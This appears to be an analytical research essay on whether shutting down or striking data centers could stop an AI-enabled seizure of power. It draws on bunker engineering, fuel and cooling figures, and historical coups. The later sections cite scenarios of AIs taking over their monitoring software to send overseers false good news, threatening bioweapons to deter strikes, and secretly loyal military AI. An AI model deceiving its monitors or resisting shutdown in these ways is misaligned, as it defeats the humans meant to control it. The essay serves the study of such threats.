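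Analysts disagree about how much protection is worth buying. Connor Martin, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks data centers are hard to defend because they are big and can't move. He doubts that Amazon or its rivals can promise Gulf customers no more disruption, and notes that insurance there is getting more expensive. Insurers are charging more because they expect larger losses, which doesn't mean protection is useless. Harris and Harris think that simple additions would block the cheapest attacks.

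A net that stops a $50,000 drone may force the attacker to use a missile costing a million dollars or more. Most saboteurs and rebel groups couldn't afford that, but an air force easily could.

### What burial did for Iran's nuclear sites

The war of June 2025 tested deep burial against heavy bombs. Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow lies under roughly 80 to 90 metres of mountain. On 22 June, American B-2 bombers dropped twelve 13.6-tonne bombs on it. An early American intelligence assessment found that the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had set its programme back by months, while the Pentagon later put the delay at up to two years. Fordow was vulnerable despite its depth, but probably only the United States could have seriously damaged it from the air without nuclear weapons.

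Iran's other main enrichment plant, at Natanz, shows the limits of burying only part of a site. On 13 June, Israel destroyed the plant's above-ground electricity supply. The International Atomic Energy Agency at first saw no sign that bombs had hit the underground halls, but warned that the loss of power might have damaged the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

A data center depends far more on the surface for power and cooling than an enrichment plant does. If each of Fordow's roughly 2,700 centrifuges drew 500 W, including supporting equipment, the plant would need 1.35 MW. A 100 MW data center would draw 74 times as much power and have to remove 74 times as much heat. Its chips tolerate shaking better than centrifuges do, but they overheat within minutes without cooling.

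Inspectors also lost track of more than 400 kg of Iran's highly enriched uranium after the war. A copy of a model's weights could survive an attack in the same way and would be much easier to move.

### Why a large site can't vanish underground

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat. Rock can't absorb much of this heat because it conducts heat slowly. If tunnel walls were 20 °C warmer than the surrounding rock, each square metre would absorb about 33 W on average over the first month. A 100 MW site would need about 3 million square metres of wall to absorb its heat, so in practice it has to send the heat outside in air or water.

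The quantities follow from simple formulas:

heat = power × time

water evaporated = heat ÷ 2.4 megajoules per kilogram

diesel = electricity ÷ 4 kWh per litre

| Needs of a 100 MW site | One week | 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, nearly all of which becomes heat | 16.8 GWh | 72 GWh |
| Water, if evaporation removes the heat | 25,000 cubic metres | 108,000 cubic metres |
| Water, if a stored supply absorbs the heat by warming 20 °C | 720,000 cubic metres | 3.1 million cubic metres |
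| Diesel, if generators supply all the power | 4.2 million litres | 18 million litres |
| Tanker loads of diesel | 140 | 600 |

A sealed site that stored its heat in an underground reservoir would need a cube of water about 90 metres on each side to run for a week. Cooling with running water is much easier. A flow of 2.4 cubic metres a second, warmed by 10 °C, removes 100 MW of heat, but the site then depends on a river, lake or sea and on the pipes leading to it.

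The largest underground data centers therefore tend to be near cold water. The Lefdal mine in Norway is cooled with water from a fjord, and its operator advertises room for about 200 MW. Green Mountain's site near Stavanger, in a former NATO ammunition store, has a capacity of roughly 25 MW and is also cooled by a fjord. Pionen, a Cold War shelter under 30 metres of granite in Stockholm, has backup engines that produce about 1.5 MW. Supplying the computers at Colossus 2 would take at least six sites like Lefdal.

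But 1.5 MW could power 750 accelerators, which could run about 43,000 coding agents at NVIDIA's reported rate. A small site can also go without outside cooling for a while if it stores enough water to absorb its heat. The 0.35 MW installation that runs 10,000 agents would need about 11,000 cubic metres for a month, or a little over four Olympic swimming pools. Burial is therefore most practical for planning, propaganda and hacking, which could also run on a few racks in an office building.

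### What Russia and the UAE plan to bury

Rostelecom, Russia's largest internet provider, plans to build underground data centers and is talking to the mining company Nornickel about building one together. Sources told the newspaper Vedomosti that underground data centers could withstand drones and certain missile strikes, according to Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026). Rostelecom treats burial as the last of three levels of protection, after backing up data and spreading services over several sites.

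Putin has also ordered plans for new data centers in two coal regions, Kemerovo and Yakutia, by the end of the year. The digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that data centers "need to dig in" and that he would rather move them underground than abroad. Trapnell (2026), in *Russia Maps Out New Data Center Plans*, cites an analyst's estimate that building in a former mine could cost two to five times as much, partly because of groundwater and staffing. The ministry is also considering former open-cast pits, according to Kommersant's *Минцифры допустило размещение дата-центров в бывших угольных разрезах* (2026). An open pit has no roof, so a data center there would still need cover against attack from above.

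The extra cost of building underground may be easier to bear for an AI site, because much of the money goes on chips. Suppose a one-gigawatt site costs $30 billion, including $10 billion for buildings and power. If going underground raises that $10 billion two to five times and leaves the rest unchanged, the total rises to between $40 billion and $70 billion, or 1.3 to 2.3 times the original price.

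Underground data centers also take time to build, usually at least 9 to 12 months, according to a consultant at the Russian security company Positive Technologies (Попов, 2026, *Эксперт оценил сроки запуска подземных центров обработки данных в РФ*). A new data center usually takes 18 to 36 months, so this estimate probably applies to modest sites in existing mines.

The UAE is planning on a much larger scale. It had intended to build a 5 GW AI campus on 26 square kilometres of Abu Dhabi, but officials began revising the plan after the Iranian attacks, according to six people cited in the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). The first gigawatt will probably go ahead with added protection, while the rest is spread around the country. Officials are considering putting some of the new data centers underground, and those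 with the most sensitive data inside mountains. They are also adding interceptors and jamming equipment to the design, and will probably add blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling.

Reuters could not find out how close the plan is to completion or what the changes would cost, and the company leading the project says work is progressing as planned. Still, the reported changes rely more on dispersal than on burial, so even a wealthy government with mountains available apparently doesn't intend to put 5 GW underground.

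### Sitting out a siege

Storing fuel is much cheaper than digging. The 18 million litres that a 100 MW site burns in 30 days would fit in a tank 20 metres high and 34 metres across. At $1 a litre, the fuel would cost $18 million, less than 1 per cent of the price of a $3 billion site. If the operator cut the load to 1 MW, the same fuel would last more than eight years, which is longer than diesel normally keeps.

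Generators are hard to run underground, though. They turn about 60 per cent of the fuel's energy into heat, so a site making 100 MW of electricity from diesel gives off 250 MW of heat, including the heat from its computers. They also need a lot of fresh air and somewhere to send their exhaust. An operator can put them on the surface, where an attacker can reach them, or keep them underground and build much more ventilation and cooling.

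Opponents can also cut a besieged site's cables, so its agents need a satellite or radio link to act on anything outside.

### Hidden and remote sites

A large data center is hard to hide, even apart from the heat it gives off, because hundreds of builders, suppliers and engineers know where it is. The site of the UAE's first gigawatt of data center capacity, near Al Dhafra Air Base, was not public when Iran's armed forces released a video in April showing it on a map, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two people familiar with the project confirmed the location to Reuters.

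Iran tried to keep Fordow secret, but the United States, Britain and France found the plant while it was under construction and exposed it in 2009, before it was operating. By the estimate above, it would have needed about a seventieth of the power of a 100 MW data center.

Distance offers some protection against drones. Kemerovo is more than 3,000 km from Ukraine, while the petrochemical complex that Ukrainian drones hit in August was about 1,300 km away. But according to Stein, Ukraine smuggled over 100 small drones into Russia in commercial trucks in 2025 and used them against air bases thousands of miles from the border.

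A remote site may also be easier to attack because an opponent who can destroy it without killing civilians has one less reason to hesitate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend remote sites for AI training so that a strike would harm fewer bystanders, DatacenterDynamics reports. This is good advice for governments that expect to sabotage each other's projects, but a power seeker would want its opponents to hesitate.

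### Neighbours an attacker wants to spare

A power seeker could instead build a data center beside a hospital, a foreign embassy or a crowded housing estate. The law of armed conflict forbids using civilians to shield a military target, but an attacker still has to count the civilians when judging whether an attack is proportionate. An air force might therefore leave the site alone, depending on how scrupulous it is.

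Supplying heat to nearby homes could also discourage others from shutting a site down. Some Nordic data centers already sell waste heat to local heating networks. If a home needs 3 kW in winter, a 100 MW site could warm about 33,000 homes, and shutting it down in January would leave them cold unless the network had spare boilers. An owner could arrange this openly and be praised for saving energy.

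Neighbours can also attract attacks. Al Dhafra hosts American troops, whose presence might deter a weak attacker and would probably bring good air defences. But Iran targeted the base during the war, so a data center beside it could be damaged by near misses even if nobody aimed at it.

None of this stops the police, who can enter a building in a crowded city without harming the neighbours. Political shielding therefore protects a power seeker much better from foreign bombers than from a government that still controls its own territory.

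### Who could build such a site

A head of state can openly build a hardened site and plausibly say it is for protection against foreign attack. Russia and the UAE already have that reason. A head of state can also take over sites that others have hardened. In Russia, the August decree lets the state take temporary control of facilities with poor drone protection. According to Мулько (2026), in *Путин подписал указ о мерах безопасности критической инфраструктуры РФ*, the decree covers energy, industry, communications and transport, and any other facility especially important to security, the economy or the population. Udinmwen (2026), in *Russian companies are allegedly looking abroad for data centers*, reports that Putin later ordered an emergency seizure of data center capacity, after Ukrainian strikes had pushed domestic clouds to 90 per cent of capacity.

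However, burial doesn't protect a ruler from the people who run and defend the site. Technicians can switch off a machine under 80 metres of rock as easily as one on the surface, and air-defence crews can refuse to fire. A ruler could replace some of these people with AI, but would then have to trust that AI with the site it runs on.

Company leaders could build a data center in a bunker and stock it with fuel, but not secretly, because a large site needs planning permission, heavy electrical equipment and tens of thousands of chips. The government might even welcome this as protection against foreign saboteurs. It would be much less likely to let the company own missiles. Even in wartime Russia, the central bank and Sberbank needed a June 2026 law to be allowed to stop drone attacks themselves. Without weapons, the leaders could delay the police behind thick doors and perhaps use the time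 to copy model weights or erase evidence. But the police could surround the site and arrest anyone who came out.

An outside group could afford a disused bunker. One criminal business in Germany bought a former military complex at Traben-Trarbach and ran servers for illegal online markets several floors underground. The authorities knew about the building and investigated its owners for years. In September 2019, police arrested seven people and seized about 200 servers in an operation against the site involving more than 600 officers.

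## Whether a seizure of power would be over before its computing was struck

German authorities investigated the bunker at Traben-Trarbach for years before they raided it, but a coup can be over in a night. According to the first half of premise 4, losing the computing hurts the power seeker before the power seeker has won. This is a claim about a race, and opponents who try to shut down the AI win it only if

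time to notice + time to decide + time to act + reserve time < time the power seeker needs to win

The time opponents have to disable the plotters' data center runs from the start of the bid for power. It can end early, because plotters who have launched autonomous drones may no longer need the data center. Closing it after that, even within the hour, could change very little.

### How long each step takes

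An attempt to seize power can take minutes or years to notice. In Turkey in 2016, soldiers closed two bridges in Istanbul, and 65 minutes later the prime minister announced on live television that a coup was under way, according to Associated Press' *How Turkey's failed coup unfolded, hour by hour*. A secret loyalty inside an AI model might go undetected for years.

How long a decision takes depends on who has to agree. South Korean lawmakers needed less than three hours to gather and vote down martial law in 2024. The US Supreme Court took eight weeks to rule against Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Microsoft took 50 days to cut off Unit 8200 after a newspaper exposed it.

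Cutting off computing is quickest when its owner obeys orders. Anthropic took two models offline within hours of receiving an order, whereas Ukraine took four days to hit three Yandex sites with drones.

Reserve time depends on how the data center is stopped. It is zero if police switch off the machines or a missile destroys them. If a utility cuts the power line, stored diesel can usually run the whole site for one to three days and a small part of it for much longer.

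Incirlik Air Base in Turkey kept working on backup power for six days after losing its outside power during the 2016 coup attempt. American aircraft were using the base to attack the Islamic State. The power went out on 16 July, as the government began to move against the accused plotters, who included the base's Turkish commander (Washington Examiner, *Power back on at Turkish air base U.S. uses for ISIS ops*). The base ran on generators until 22 July (U.S. European Command, *Power restored at Incirlik Air Base*), and its communications squadron kept telephone and computer links running on backup power (Incirlik Air Base, *39th CS keeps comm channels open*). A military spokesman called the effect on operations "exceedingly minimal" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Power Back at Incirlik, Life Returns to Normal*).

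The Turkish government had declared the coup defeated by the evening of the U.S. air base's first day without power. The base needed far less electricity than a large AI site and was not under siege. Power Magazine's *Turmoil in Turkey Cuts Power to U.S. Military Base* notes that fuel could be flown in, though relying on that indefinitely would have been complicated. Still, opponents with only hours to act would probably have to enter or destroy the data center, because cutting its power would take too long to work.

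### What officers expect of one another

Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. Older accounts treat a coup either as a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, or as a kind of election, in which officers back the side they prefer. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) explains why Singh rejects both. Each side wants to rule the country and avoid a civil war, so neither wants to use much force. Most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said they had joined the side they expected to win, whatever their politics.

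A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose an officer who backs a failed coup goes to prison, a loss of 100 units, and one who opposes a successful coup loses a career, worth 20. Backing the winner costs nothing. The officer should then join only if

chance of success > cost of backing a failure ÷ (cost of backing a failure + cost of opposing a success)

With these numbers the threshold is 100 ÷ 120, or about 83 per cent. An officer who thinks the coup has a 90 per cent chance of success will join it, but one who thinks it has a 70 per cent chance will not.

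A shutdown could therefore defeat a coup without disabling every machine. If the plotters' robots stopped working in front of the parliament, officers who had given the coup a 90 per cent chance of success might lower it to 70 and change sides. But the failure has to be visible, and nobody outside will notice if a utility disconnects a data center and the center's generators take over.

Officers' expectations also depend on who is leading the coup. *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup* reports Singh's finding that almost 70 per cent of coups from the top of the military succeeded, compared with just over 40 per cent from the middle ranks and under 30 per cent from the bottom. A head of state or a senior general would start with this advantage. A company's chief executive has no military rank, and so would need either allies in the military or machines that could win without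 them.

Singh's theory doesn't describe robots that obey only the plotters, because they would obey regardless of who seemed likely to win, but it still describes the people around them. Davidson suggests in the AXRP interview that 10 per cent of military AI systems could be enough to seize power if they were secretly loyal and the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Opponents would then have to stop the loyal tenth, or persuade whoever controls the other systems to use them.

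Singh's theory has critics. Seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and Orbach thinks he underrates ideology. In 1936, some senior Japanese officers sympathised with a revolt in Tokyo until the emperor, whom the army regarded as divine, ordered them to crush it. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* cites a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana that failed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters, even though the plotters had controlled the flow of information. These objections are encouraging for the plotters' opponents, because if some officers will defend a constitution even when they expect to lose, some technicians might switch off a data center before they know who is winning.

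### Three failed coups

On 19 August 1991, a group of senior Soviet officials announced that they had taken over from Mikhail Gorbachev. The group had the support of all the top officers and planned to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. According to Orbach, Yeltsin's side spread the idea that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey and cancelled the attack at the last moment. The coup collapsed on 21 August.

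The Soviet coup attempt of August 1991 involved no AI, but obedient robots would have solved the plotters' main problem, which was that troops would not follow orders to attack. If the robots had depended on a data center near Moscow, Yeltsin's supporters would have had nearly two days between the announcement of the coup and the planned assault to get into it. That might have been long enough with the help of its staff. Cutting the site's power might not have stopped the robots in time, because backup generators with two days of diesel would have kept it running until the assault.

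The Turkish coup moved faster. Soldiers closed the bridges at 10 p.m. on 15 July 2016 and made a newsreader announce a military takeover on state television at 12:13 a.m. Thirteen minutes later, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan spoke on CNN Türk through a presenter's phone and called people into the streets. More than 130 soldiers surrendered on one of the bridges at 6:30 a.m., eight and a half hours after the coup began.

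If AI had been flying the plotters' jets from a data center, shutting it down before they bombed parliament at 2:32 a.m. could have saved lives. But shutting down networks generally would probably have helped the plotters, because Erdoğan needed a phone connection and a working television channel. The Irish Times' *Timeline* reports that two monitoring groups found access to Facebook, Twitter and YouTube was already restricted. Singh told On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook* that the plotters had failed to shut down CNN Türk in time, and that their anonymous statement lacked credibility. Opponents of an AI-enabled coup would need to switch off the plotters' machines while keeping their own communications running, which is difficult if both sides use the same data centers.

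South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law at 10:23 p.m. on 3 December 2024, according to *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul* (2024). Police blocked the gate of the National Assembly, and dozens of armed soldiers entered the building (CSIS, *Yoon Declares Martial Law in South Korea*, 2024). The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all members demands it (Library of Congress, 2024). The speaker climbed a fence to get in and opened the session at 12:35 a.m. Lawmakers voted 190 to 0 at 1:02 a.m., Newsday reports, and martial law ended at about 4:30 a.m.

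Computing might have decided the outcome in Seoul if robots had surrounded the Assembly. Reuters calls the lawmakers' swift vote central to Yoon's failure, and they could vote only because they got past the police and soldiers. Robots might have kept them out. Anyone trying to stop the robots by shutting down a data center would have had little more than two hours, and would have had to act before the lawmakers met, without a vote to support the order. Only people already at the site, or police close by, could have acted in time.

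All three of these coups failed, so they may give a misleading idea of how long a successful one takes. In the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, 54 per cent of coup attempts succeeded (472 realised coups and 408 failed attempts). Singh says that the stronger the plotters are, the quicker and less bloody the coup is, so opponents of a well-prepared coup might have less time than the Turkish government did.

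A coup that succeeds quickly can still be reversed from abroad. In February 1964, soldiers in Gabon overthrew the president, and French troops restored him within about two days. Forethought, which dates the coup to 1963 and puts the number of soldiers at 150, lists it among its examples of successful coups by small forces. France had forces nearby and faced a small, poorly armed opponent, so the case is weak evidence about a coup in a nuclear power. But it shows that a foreign government can sometimes decide and act within days.

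### Three scenarios in numbers

The history of coups covers only part of the problem. Powell and Thyne, who maintain a widely used dataset, define a coup as an open and illegal attempt by soldiers or other powerful state insiders to remove the country's leader. This leaves out company leaders, who are not part of the state, and presidents who gradually remove the limits on their own power. The table therefore uses assumed times for three kinds of bid for power. The eight-week figure for an emergency decision comes from the steel case.

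| Bid and response | Notice | Decide | Act | Reserve time | Total | Time needed to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden coup, police enter the site | 1 hour | 3 hours | 2 hours | None | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| Sudden coup, utility cuts the power | 1 hour | 3 hours | Minutes | 48 hours | 52 hours | 12 hours |
| Sudden coup, foreign air strike | 1 hour | 24 hours | 12 hours | None | 37 hours | 12 hours |
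| Company build-up, emergency seizure | 60 days | 56 days | 2 days | None | 118 days | 180 days |
| Company build-up, antitrust case | 60 days | 3 years | 2 days | None | Over 3 years | 180 days |
| Gradual takeover by a head of state | 1 year | 2 years | 1 month | 3 days | 3.1 years | 5 years |

In the sudden coup, only the police arrive in time, with six hours to spare. They need to know which building to enter, and they need an order from someone with authority. If the plotters need only five hours, or if officials argue for ten hours instead of three, the police are too late as well. A government could save time by settling in advance who may order a shutdown and on what grounds. But that authority would be dangerous if a power seeker held it, as would a remote off-switch on chips.

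In the second kind of bid, an AI company openly builds factories and robots for six months before using them to take over. Building an army is normally slow and conspicuous, but Forethought expects AI to change this, because a single project's systems could do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Officials would still see the factories, and after noticing them would have 118 days to decide on a seizure and two more to carry it out, provided that the company couldn't defend itself before then.

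If the company's robots could hold off the police from day 100, an attempt to seize its data centers on day 118 would fail, even though the company would still need two more months to take power.

Officials would also struggle to judge how urgent the matter was. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone brings as much AI progress as the previous three years did. An assessment of the company's robots made in the first month could be badly out of date by the fourth.

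The head of state's opponents have nearly two years to spare on paper. Their problem is agreeing on when to act. Davidson notes in the AXRP interview that an executive coup has no distinct moment, and that people usually identify one only near the end of the process, if at all. Meanwhile the ruler is replacing the judges, police chiefs and regulators who could order a shutdown. What matters is the gap between two dates:

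time available = date when opponents lose the power to act − date when enough of them agree to act

If a ruler controls the courts and police by the end of the third year, but most opponents are convinced only when the ruler dissolves the legislature in the fifth, the time to act has run out before they are convinced. Yoon's opponents recognized the threat in time because he declared martial law on television, and the constitution set out how they could respond. A patient ruler would avoid such an obvious move. Fixed legal dates can sometimes still alert opponents, since it is hard to disguise a cancelled election or a president who stays on after the final term expires.

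### How a power seeker could delay or deter the strike

The researcher Carl Shulman discussed attacks on data centers at length in a 2023 podcast interview, Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He was describing a takeover by AI systems acting for themselves, so only part of his reasoning applies to human plotters.

Shulman says an AI takeover would be most vulnerable in its earliest phases, because giant server farms are limited in number and easy to identify. He therefore expects the AIs to begin in secret. If they had gained control of the software meant to monitor them, they could keep sending people good news while people built more data centers and robots for them. Company leaders would have the same reason for secrecy, and they wouldn't need to break into the monitoring software because they already own it.

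Officials may delay a shutdown even after they discover a threat, because they can't tell how serious it is. Karnofsky suggests in his Cold Takes essay that everyone might see AIs gathering resources and behaving badly while the full scale of the threat stayed unclear. If a successful coup would do 100 times as much harm as a needless shutdown, then based on the harms alone, officials should act once they think a coup is more than about 1 per cent likely. But an official who shuts down a major company by mistake may lose a job or face a lawsuit, while one who waits can share the blame with others who waited. So officials will probably demand much stronger evidence than the harms alone would justify.

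A power seeker could also threaten to retaliate. Shulman imagines AIs that have shown they can kill most of the population with biological weapons. A government might then hesitate to destroy their servers, as it would hesitate to attack a nuclear power. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objects that governments should accept even terrible losses rather than give up all power to the AIs. Shulman replies that governments would have to choose between certain death now and a promise of good treatment that might be kept. He thinks the threat alone would not be enough for a takeover but could hold off many countermeasures.

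Such a threat is less believable from human plotters than from an AI, because they would be destroying the country they hoped to rule and might die themselves. Shulman points out that an AI may not mind losing individual copies as long as some survive. The threat also works only if the power seeker could still carry it out after losing the data center. A head of state with nuclear weapons could, at least against foreign attackers, but those weapons are of little use against a technician or a police officer inside the building. Company leaders would first have to develop a weapon in secret, so they would need more time to win.

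The last way to delay a strike is to interfere with the people ordering it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officers hack the AI system that advises most of the military, and it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and is already complete. This works like Singh's radio broadcast but is more persuasive, because each officer hears it from a trusted adviser. Officers would still believe the message after the AI stopped running, at least until they spoke to one another. In another scenario, a president hacks the army's robots, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. Shulman similarly describes a government that gives its automated military an order and nothing happens.

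In the 12-hour coup, plotters who delayed the police order by more than six hours would seize power before their computing was struck. But some responses don't depend on military networks. On the night of the Turkish coup, city buses and refuse lorries blockaded army barracks soon after Erdoğan's call. Guards and engineers at a data center could likewise act without orders from the capital, if they believed something was wrong and weren't too frightened to try.

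### Holding power afterwards

Even after seizing power, a ruler who has replaced soldiers, police and officials with AI can lose that AI to an accident, a disobedient insider or a foreign attack. After an accidental battery fire at South Korea's government data center in Daejeon, restoring the last systems took 95 days.

Small yearly risks add up if they stay constant. If the chance of an outage bringing down the regime is 5 per cent each year, the regime has a 60 per cent chance of lasting 10 years and a 36 per cent chance of lasting 20. But if it halves the risk every year, by spreading out its machines and replacing untrustworthy staff, it has about a 90 per cent chance of never falling this way. So the weaker form of the argument, that a ruler can't hold power through AI, depends largely on whether the ruler can keep reducing the risk.

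An outage wouldn't remove anyone from power unless people took advantage of it. Shulman thinks rebellion against an AI-run government would be hopeless, since cameras and microphones in billions of phones could expose every rebel. He is probably right while the system is running, but reading all that data takes a great deal of computing, so it would go unread during an outage. Everyone would also see at the same time that the robots in the streets had stalled. Singh considers this kind of common knowledge essential, and he contrasts broadcasts, which create it, with Twitter, which spreads information privately.

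But the opposition would have to move quickly. Robots with enough onboard autonomy could keep operating for hours or days without the data centers, and people who had lived under close surveillance would have had little chance to organise beforehand.

Yoon's attempt to avoid arrest suggests how machines would change such a confrontation. Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, reports that the court upheld a seven-year sentence for offences that included using presidential security forces to resist arrest. The guards turned investigators away on 3 January 2025, but most of them stood aside on 15 January. Robot guards wouldn't have stood aside, but if they had needed a data center, the authorities would have had 12 days to shut it down, several times longer than stored diesel usually lasts at full load.

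Foreign governments have the most reason to intervene early. Forethought warns that a coup in the country leading AI development could eventually let its leaders dominate the rest of the world, after which nobody abroad would be strong enough to strike. But in the first weeks, those governments may still be arguing over whether a coup has happened.

### Finding human supporters or safer machines

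A ruler who recruits people again can survive an outage, and recruiting may be easier after the takeover than before it. By Singh's logic, officers who would never have joined the plot may serve the new government once they expect it to last. Regular pay and fear of punishment would persuade others. A reserve of 20,000 police officers paid $50,000 each would cost $1 billion a year, a third of the price of a single 100 MW AI site. An AI-enabled coup could thus become an ordinary dictatorship within months, and by then bombing its data centers would no longer be enough to bring it down.

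A government can change its staff quickly. In the year after Turkey's failed 2016 coup, Erdoğan's government dismissed some 100,000 public employees and arrested more than 50,000 people, yet the state kept functioning. But Erdoğan was an elected president who could draw on millions of supporters, and a usurper who had relied on AI might have very few.

A ruler who relies on human supporters also needs their cooperation, which AI was supposed to make unnecessary. Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied and would not cooperate. A ruler with a human police force has to keep it content, and may have to govern less harshly as a result. Forethought expects some rulers to replace even their loyal supporters with AI. Those rulers would face fewer refusals but would be more vulnerable to an outage.

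Protecting the machines takes longer than hiring people. A ruler could set up backup servers for planning and basic surveillance within weeks, but building a new site, underground or not, usually takes between nine months and three years. If a regime faced a constant 5 per cent risk of falling each year and needed three years to protect its sites, it would have a 14 per cent chance of falling first. If the early years were much more dangerous, with a risk of 30 per cent a year, that chance would be 66 per cent. Nobody knows which figure is closer, because no regime has yet relied on AI to rule.

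A head of state is in the best position to get through those years, because the party, civil service and army may never have been fully replaced by machines. Company leaders who overthrew a government would own plenty of computing, but they would depend on it for longer because the officials and soldiers they inherited had been loyal to somebody else. An outside group would have the hardest time. A few hidden racks might help it seize power, but policing a country with machines would take far more computing, which the group would probably have to get from large data centers that are easy to find.
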